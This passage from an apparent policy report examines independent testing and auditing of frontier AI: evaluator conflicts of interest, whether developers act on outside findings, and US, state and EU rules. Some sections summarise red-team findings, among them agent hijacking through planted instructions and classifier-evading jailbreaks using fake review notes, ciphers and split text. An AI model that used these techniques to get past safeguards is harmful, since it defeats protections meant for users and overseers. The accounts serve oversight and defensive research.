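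The checklist should ask directly about common conflicts such as a pending job offer. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover one, and METR did disclose its evaluator's talks with Anthropic, but people easily persuade themselves that their own conflicts don't matter. Disclosure also doesn't settle what an evaluator with a conflict may do. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from two American heart associations that might suit a field with few experts. Under that rule, panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a conflict could explain how a company works but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

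### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the Forum published its letter. The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, in what Anthropic's chief executive called its largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to corporate technology chiefs, develop services for industries such as banking and healthcare, and invest together in a centre for designing new products.

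Accenture is therefore a customer of Anthropic and helps sell its models. A report that Claude was unsafe could put off clients Accenture wants to win. The Forum's letter excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, so Accenture fails the first condition.

Accenture's size gives it some financial independence from Anthropic. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even the full $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would add only about 0.3%. A small non-profit, by contrast, might collapse if it lost its main funder. Accenture also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it does have a reason to want businesses to trust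 AI models in general.

Internal barriers at Accenture could keep the evaluators apart from the people who sell Claude, but both groups would still belong to the same company. US law addresses a similar problem by barring accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. An equivalent rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling Claude.

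The arrangement does better on some of the letter's other conditions. Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, so it does not rely on one organisation or one kind of expertise. It has promised access comparable to an employee's, although the letter asks for the access of senior risk staff. But the investment Anthropic expects to make does not guarantee that Accenture would keep its funding after a harsh report.

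### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The White House accord of 29 September calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, thinks this promise has a serious gap because the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could both keep the promise even if one hired a much less rigorous assessor.

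Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then assesses them. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to record how they manage conflicts. She also wants them to use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, hold accreditation.

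Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would benefit if developers had to hire accredited firms. The article's description of the gap is still fair. The Forum's conditions likewise suit many of its own members, because a research non-profit can more easily forgo other commercial business with a developer than a consultancy can.

The two sets of rules are largely compatible, but they differ over a firm like Accenture. Desai would have the firm disclose its business with Anthropic and show how it manages the conflict of interest, while the Forum would rule it out as a tester. If Desai reads the accord correctly, the accord requires neither these disclosures nor the firm's exclusion.

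## Do companies act on what outside testers find?

Even independent and accurate testing can change nothing if the company ignores the report. The most direct evidence on how often companies respond comes from a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. They could match only 25 of 179 significant safety findings (14%) to a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

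### How the study counted

Casper and his co-authors worked from evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the findings in steps:

| Group | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Published evaluations of frontier AI |
| Findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
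| Adverse findings | 211 | Evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer |
| Significant findings | 179 | Adverse findings that met risk criteria set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 (86% of 179) | No specific, proportionate mitigation that the company had documented and attributed |

The researchers used the frontier developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the adverse findings as concerns they don't share.

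The study's definition of a response is stricter. The company had to adopt a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the outside finding. Suppose a university team shows that a chatbot explains how to make a poison if the user writes in a rare language. The study would not count it as a response if the developer retrained its filter on that language a week later without telling anyone, announced "better multilingual safety" without mentioning the team, or thanked the team but did nothing.

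A developer that refuses to make a change and explains why doesn't meet the definition either, even if it shows that the chatbot's answer was useless to a poisoner. Corrections to a document, such as those METR expected Anthropic to make to a risk report, probably wouldn't meet it either.

The researchers also found documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. A developer that ignored a finding seldom had to fear government enforcement.

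### How many repairs could the study have missed?

Nobody knows how many of the 154 findings led to a repair that the company kept quiet or didn't credit to the tester. If none did, companies acted on 14% of the significant findings. If half did, they acted on 102 of 179, or 57%. Either figure would be consistent with the study's conclusion that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify.

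Security concerns are unlikely to explain companies' silence in all 154 cases. Companies can have good reason not to describe a repair, since the description can point attackers towards similar flaws, but a short acknowledgement need not reveal how an attack works. Companies also like to publicise their work with respected testers, which gives them a reason to speak.

The 449 reports also leave out findings that testers gave only to the company and never published. Companies are probably more likely to fix these flaws, because the tester is often already working with the engineers. Including these findings would lower the 86%, but it would take 129 of them, all with adequate responses, to bring the figure down to half. There could have been that many over three and a half years, since the UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports in a few months of 2025.

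Companies may also keep unfavourable findings private without fixing the problems, which would make the published record look better than it should. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside testers gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. If those experts rated a danger too low, the public might never learn that an outsider had found it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

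The study has two smaller limitations. If a finding was published in August 2026, the company had at most three and a half months to respond before the study came out. Casper also has a position in this debate, having co-written the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and researchers with other views might judge differently what counts as "proportionate".

### Repairs after government tests

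In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the British and American government institutes had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of a single flaw. In July 2025, the American institute, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. The institute had early access, but it appears to have found the flaws in the released version.

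Its experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day, but doesn't mention a retest.

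The British institute's work with OpenAI did include retests. From May 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. Each time the testers got through, OpenAI strengthened its defences and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI changed product settings that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of its classifiers (programs that detect harmful content).

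According to OpenAI, the institute believes that the full system became substantially stronger. After the repairs, the testers could still find a universal jailbreak, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, but an ordinary attacker who set off that many flags would probably be banned.

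Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Both institutes tried several versions, before and after release:

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false note that a person had already reviewed the material got it past the classifiers | Patched the flaw |
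| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the system missed them | Redesigned the safeguards to deal with the underlying type of weakness |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Attackers could split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

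The redesign is the most impressive of these changes, because a patch for one jailbreak may leave dozens of variants working. The institutes continued to have access to newer versions, so they could have checked the fixes, but Anthropic reports no results from such checks.

Both companies chose which examples to publish, and both had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. The institutes have endorsed the accounts only in general terms. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts and adds no test results. NIST, the American centre's parent agency, cites the posts as evidence of concrete improvements. Still, the companies' accounts are specific enough to show that engineers changed products because of what outside testers found.

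A company can also build a safeguard with an outside body, and a search for replies to published findings may miss it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic runs it on real Claude conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers.

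### A repair the tester could not check

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute's experts needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated its cybersecurity safeguards, even when the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. OpenAI reported that its own campaigns with outside attackers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

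The institute could not confirm this because, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented it from properly testing the final safeguards. OpenAI released the model anyway. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that companies had no obligation to listen to the institutes. It also acknowledged that the new safeguards might hold and that OpenAI had other defences, such as banning suspicious accounts.

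The Belfer study's definition of a response could include a repair like this, because a company can announce and credit a specific change without anyone checking that it works. The study may therefore count some failed repairs and leave out some successful ones.

The companies' own policies leave them free to skip a retest. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to involve outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to do so "when available and feasible". Under this wording, a company facing a launch date can decide that another round of testing isn't appropriate or feasible.

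### Telling a silent repair from no repair

The simplest way to check whether a company has fixed a flaw is to repeat the original attack. The attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so if nobody had fixed the flaws, five attempts in a row would fail only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A less reliable attack needs more attempts. If a jailbreak works 1 time in 20, it would have to fail 59 times in a row before the chance of that happening without a fix fell below 5%.

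A retest should also include variations on the attack, in case the company has blocked only the exact wording the testers reported. Testers with a long record are well placed to run retests. UK AISI, for example, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and could try its old attacks on each new model.

A retest can show that a flaw has disappeared, but not why. The company may have replaced the model for commercial reasons, and the new one may happen to resist the attack. To find out whether the company acted on the tester's report, someone has to check its internal records for when the report arrived, who assessed it, what the engineers changed and whether they cited it.

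*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that most outside evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems. An embedded evaluator might get it. Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and that team could look for unpublished repairs there. If every developer allowed the same, evaluators could draw 30 of the 154 findings at random and trace each one. If they found repairs for 12, they could estimate that companies had repaired between a quarter and three-fifths of the 154 without announcing it. That range would be wide, but much narrower than the present one, which runs from none to all.

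A public register of flaws would let people without inside access follow a finding too. The CVE system is such a register for ordinary software, and it gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* sets a target of three business days for acknowledging a report and asks the finder to keep the details confidential while the company works on a fix. Acknowledging a report doesn't commit the company to a repair date. The policy also directs AI safety issues to other channels, so a jailbreak may never get a CVE number.

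*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* names the lack of a flaw-reporting culture as one obstacle to repairs. A register would probably help uninvited researchers most, because they don't meet weekly with the company's engineers. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, argues that policy debates focus on in-house teams and contractors and neglect these independent researchers, even though they are more numerous and can react quickly to new problems.

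An entry could give the date of the report, the severity of the problem, the company's decision and the name of whoever retested the system, without explaining how to carry out an attack. The decision might be "repaired", "disputed" or "risk accepted", so that a company with a good reason to change nothing could say so.

### What a duty to respond looks like in medicine

The Belfer study compares AI testing with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures modelled on those fields could make AI companies respond more consistently. These procedures would cover access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

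American drug manufacturing shows how such a procedure works. When inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) find serious violations at a factory, the agency can send the company a warning letter, which it also publishes after removing trade secrets. The company normally has 15 working days to reply in writing. It has to explain how it has corrected each violation and will prevent a repeat, and give a timetable for any unfinished corrections. The FDA closes the case only after verifying the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again. If the company fails to correct the violations, the government can go to court to seize the drugs or stop production.

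Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to answer the British institute in writing about the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and the case would have stayed open until the institute had tested the final safeguards. Incident-reporting laws don't require this, because they apply after something has gone wrong, not when a tester finds a weakness.

The FDA's timetable of fifteen working days would be too slow for many AI flaws. Three weeks is about a third of the time between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI needed one business day to fix ChatGPT Agent. A sensible rule would set a deadline of days for a working jailbreak and allow longer for a flaw that requires new training. The penalties would also need to change, because a regulator could order a company to restrict a model that runs on its own servers but could not recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

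*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws similar lessons from clinical trials and from civil aviation, where the law requires organisations to report safety incidents and share what they learn. It also calls the comparison imperfect, because AI abilities change quickly and experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical outcome or an airworthiness standard. This is a stronger objection to making companies fix what testers find than to making them reply. A regulator that ordered a fix would have to be confident that the tester was right, whereas a company can reply within a few days even if it thinks the tester was wrong.

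## What do laws and government agreements require?

No federal law requires American AI developers to let outsiders test their systems or to respond to those who do. Companies have instead signed voluntary agreements with the government, and six of them have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. The first binding requirement to undergo outside audits comes from Illinois and starts in 2028. The European Union already has binding rules on testing, but they let companies assess many of their own systems.

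### Testing agreements with the US government

On 5 May 2026 the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release and do joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

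Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements in 2024, under President Biden. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the Trump administration had renegotiated both to fit its own AI policy.

The announcement describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements to products. It mentions no power to delay a release, so if the centre found a serious flaw before a launch, it would have to persuade the company to wait.

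### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

On 2 June, President Trump signed a broader order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the process measures only cyber abilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside that definition.

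The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the security of services such as power and water. Thirty days would be longer than the one to three weeks most outside evaluators have had, but it is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the order.

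A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, Tech Policy Press noted. Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but both the draft and the final order state that nothing in them authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

Officials went through the framework with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but that one person familiar with the meeting said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies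 were reportedly told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. The government would hold each model in a high-security environment and log all access, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it during the review.

If the reports are right, the limit on employees' use of the model could matter more than the 30 days. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks before they sell it. A review that paused that use would reduce a risk that ordinary pre-release tests come too late to catch.

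Smaller developers objected that only a handful of companies had taken part in the discussions. Those that release open-weight models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, because the framework appears to leave open models out. The exclusion may also help these developers, since they face no review. But it also leaves out the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan says worry Washington most.

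Other critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

Events that summer give some support to Thierer's description. In June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which Forlini writes "effectively" took them off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again. A developer that saw this happen to a rival may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. If companies feel this pressure, the secrecy is harder to defend, because the public can't tell what the government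 demands of them or whether it treats them alike.

### The White House accord

The next agreement was public and extremely short. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on one page without the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

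1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

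The second and fourth layers make someone inside the company responsible for acting on the findings, which most voluntary testing fails to do. But the accord sets no deadline for repairs and does not require the auditor to confirm that they worked.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for these promises after a meeting with the six companies, listing SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

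| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for the safeguards into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

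Companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. A new auditor could use January to learn how the company works. But a company short of time might ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. Desai warned of a similar conflict when she criticised the accord for not defining independence or who is qualified.

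The auditor's task isn't entirely clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader and more continuous. An auditor could find that every control works as designed but still think the model is dangerous because the company has too few controls.

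Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. The published terms don't specify how much access the auditors get or how often they return, and the terms provide for reports to the board but not to the public.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while the presidential adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open whether the four layers will later become law. Until then, a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure. One that lied about having an auditor might also break ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors.

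### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires disclosure instead of audits.

SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less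 than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53, but developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

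Disclosure still helps outside testers. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for sabotage before staff use it, a journalist or former employee can point out that it skipped a test. But readers usually can't discover this on their own, because the company holds the evidence.

### Illinois: the first required audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. He signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the pattern of the California and New York laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely track theirs, so it applies to roughly the same few companies.

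Illinois also requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one. The auditor must be competent and have access to the materials reasonably necessary for the work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report.

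These rules would exclude some current arrangements but not others. If Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire, one of the testers in OpenAI's embedded pilot, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, which is not the same as owning shares, so regulators or courts may have to decide whether it counts as a "financial interest". The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, the same arrangement under which pollution auditors in Gujarat reported many false results.

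McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes an audit of whether the developer complied with the law, which includes having a safety framework. The law's main limit is that this audit doesn't measure how much testing a developer does. Suppose one company promises to test each model for 200 hours with outside biologists but manages only 150, while another promises a short internal review and completes it. The first company would get the worse report even though it did much more. This kind of audit makes promises more reliable, but it can also encourage companies to promise less.

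Auditors must also work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has few settled standards of this kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An Illinois auditor can use ordinary methods to check whether a company kept records or published a report on time, but would need methods that experts still dispute to judge whether a safeguard works.

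Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. If an audit started in January 2028 and took three months, the public would see the first summary in about April or May, nearly two years after the governor signed the law. The word "high-level" allows companies to leave out details that other experts would need to check the auditor's reasoning.

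### Rules for the auditors themselves

California enacted two laws about AI auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such measures. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the name many American lawmakers use for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits.

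Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. Illinois will impose that duty in 2028. If the working groups finish in time, California may have its standards by then, and an auditor in Illinois could use them as evidence of best practice. Developers will presumably want to join those groups.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

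Congress could override these state measures. In June 2026, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily block certain state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury reported. The draft also provides for regular audits of developers. A discussion draft has no legal force, and as of early December the companies' federal commitments were still voluntary. A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian control. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", Nolan reported.

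If Congress blocked state audit laws in 2027 and federal audits began in 2029, developers would not have to undergo the Illinois audits due in 2028. A federal law could avoid this gap by leaving state requirements in force until its own took effect.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require outside testers, and its preamble allows either internal or independent external testing.

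The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets out more specific duties. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, with two exceptions. One applies when the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. The other applies when the company looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none who qualified. This could be an important exception, because the few groups able to do this work already turn down requests. A company that relies on the second exception has to allow for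 the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

The code also covers testing after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue evaluators who follow the rules on responsible conduct, which is similar to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

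The Commission, unlike the American testing centre, can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. It can do so if the company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if there are signs of a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

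High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. The supplier must complete a conformity assessment covering areas including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, the supplier does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit of some hiring software.

Outside organisations assess AI systems in two main cases. The first is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A supplier may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied official European standards. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to do this work. The notified body can see the training and test data, and can demand the trained model if it has no other reasonable way to check compliance.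 The second is AI built into a product such as a medical device, where the existing rules for that product determine whether a notified body has to examine it.

In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the EU now supervises frontier developers before it supervises most business software.

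### How the rules compare

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who chooses the tester or auditor | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements, 2026 | Voluntary | The government does the testing | Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | No duty announced | None |
| June order and framework | Voluntary | The government does the testing | Up to 30 days with a covered model | Framework itself unpublished | None |
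| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Not specified | Reports go to the board | None |
| California SB 53 | Binding, but no audit required | The company, if it uses one | Not specified | Must disclose the role of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 2027, but no audit required | The company, if it uses one | Not specified | Framework must describe the use of third parties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
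| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | The company, within independence rules | Materials reasonably necessary | High-level summary within 30 days | Civil penalties |
| EU, general-purpose models | Duty to evaluate is binding; outside tests come from a voluntary code | The company, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Adequate access under the code; the Commission can demand more | Summaries where needed to reduce risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
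| EU, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The company assesses itself or picks a notified body | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | Most listed systems go in an EU database | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The company chooses the outside evaluator unless a government does the testing itself. None of these arrangements assigns auditors to developers at random or pays auditors from a common fund, the changes that improved audit reports in Gujarat. The EU comes closest to an independent choice because the Commission can send in its own experts, but only for particular investigations.

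### Should an audit protect a company in court?

Governments can also encourage audits by offering benefits such as protection from lawsuits. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack and the victims sued its certified developer for carelessness, an immunity law would end the case. A weaker law might let the developer present its certificate as a defence, or make the court presume that the developer was careful unless the victims proved otherwise.

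An early version of California's SB 813 contained a protection of this kind. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and a certified developer could have used the certificate to defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a similar proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers who opted in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The law California enacted instead begins with standards for the verifiers.

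Supporters argue that legal protection would lead developers to accept audits that no law requires. Companies would also know in advance what counts as reasonable care, which a jury with little technical knowledge might otherwise decide years later. They might also be more open with auditors. At present, if a company commissions a frank report about its weaknesses, the report could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.

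Opponents reply that victims could lose compensation because of a certificate they had no part in issuing. They also fear that developers would do only what the certificate requires. The threat of a lawsuit discourages any kind of carelessness, including kinds that nobody has thought to put in a standard.

Protecting certified developers from liability makes them more careful if the standard requires the right precautions, and less careful if it omits them. In an invented example, a developer faces a 2% chance each year of causing harm for which it would have to pay $1 billion, an expected cost of $20 million. A new safeguard costing $8 million a year would halve that chance and save $10 million, so the developer has a financial reason to install it. If a certificate halved any payment without requiring the safeguard, installing it would save only $5 million, less than it costs. But if the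 certificate removed all liability and the standard required the safeguard, the developer would have a stronger reason to install it than before, because it would spend $8 million to avoid an expected cost of $20 million.

American law already gives some companies legal protection for following standards or passing reviews, with more caution in some cases than in others. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity standard. For medical devices, the US Supreme Court has tied protection from injury claims under state law to the depth of the FDA's review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it refused this protection for a device that had gone through a check averaging 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims about devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process, which took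 an average of 1,200 hours.

An AI audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose resembles a quick check, because the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, so it would be a poor basis for legal immunity. The developer would also have a strong motive to shop for a lenient auditor, since a certificate that saves millions in damages is worth far more than the audit fee. Its reputation did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books, though the Transparency Coalition cites the firm's later collapse as proof that auditors have a reputation to protect.

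A law could also protect developers more narrowly. It could limit the use of audit reports as evidence in court while leaving victims free to sue, which would address developers' fear of creating evidence without excusing carelessness. It could also offer only a presumption of care, limit that presumption to the risks and model version the auditor examined, and withdraw it from a company that hid information. These conditions would make the protection less valuable to developers, so fewer might volunteer.

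Compliance with one set of rules can also excuse a company from another. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules for general-purpose models, or made a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency. This could spare a company from proving the same thing three times. The EU's rules are public, but the federal route would be riskier if the agreement were as secret as the August framework, because the state would be accepting a promise whose terms its citizens could not check.

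## How are everyday business uses of AI tested and certified?

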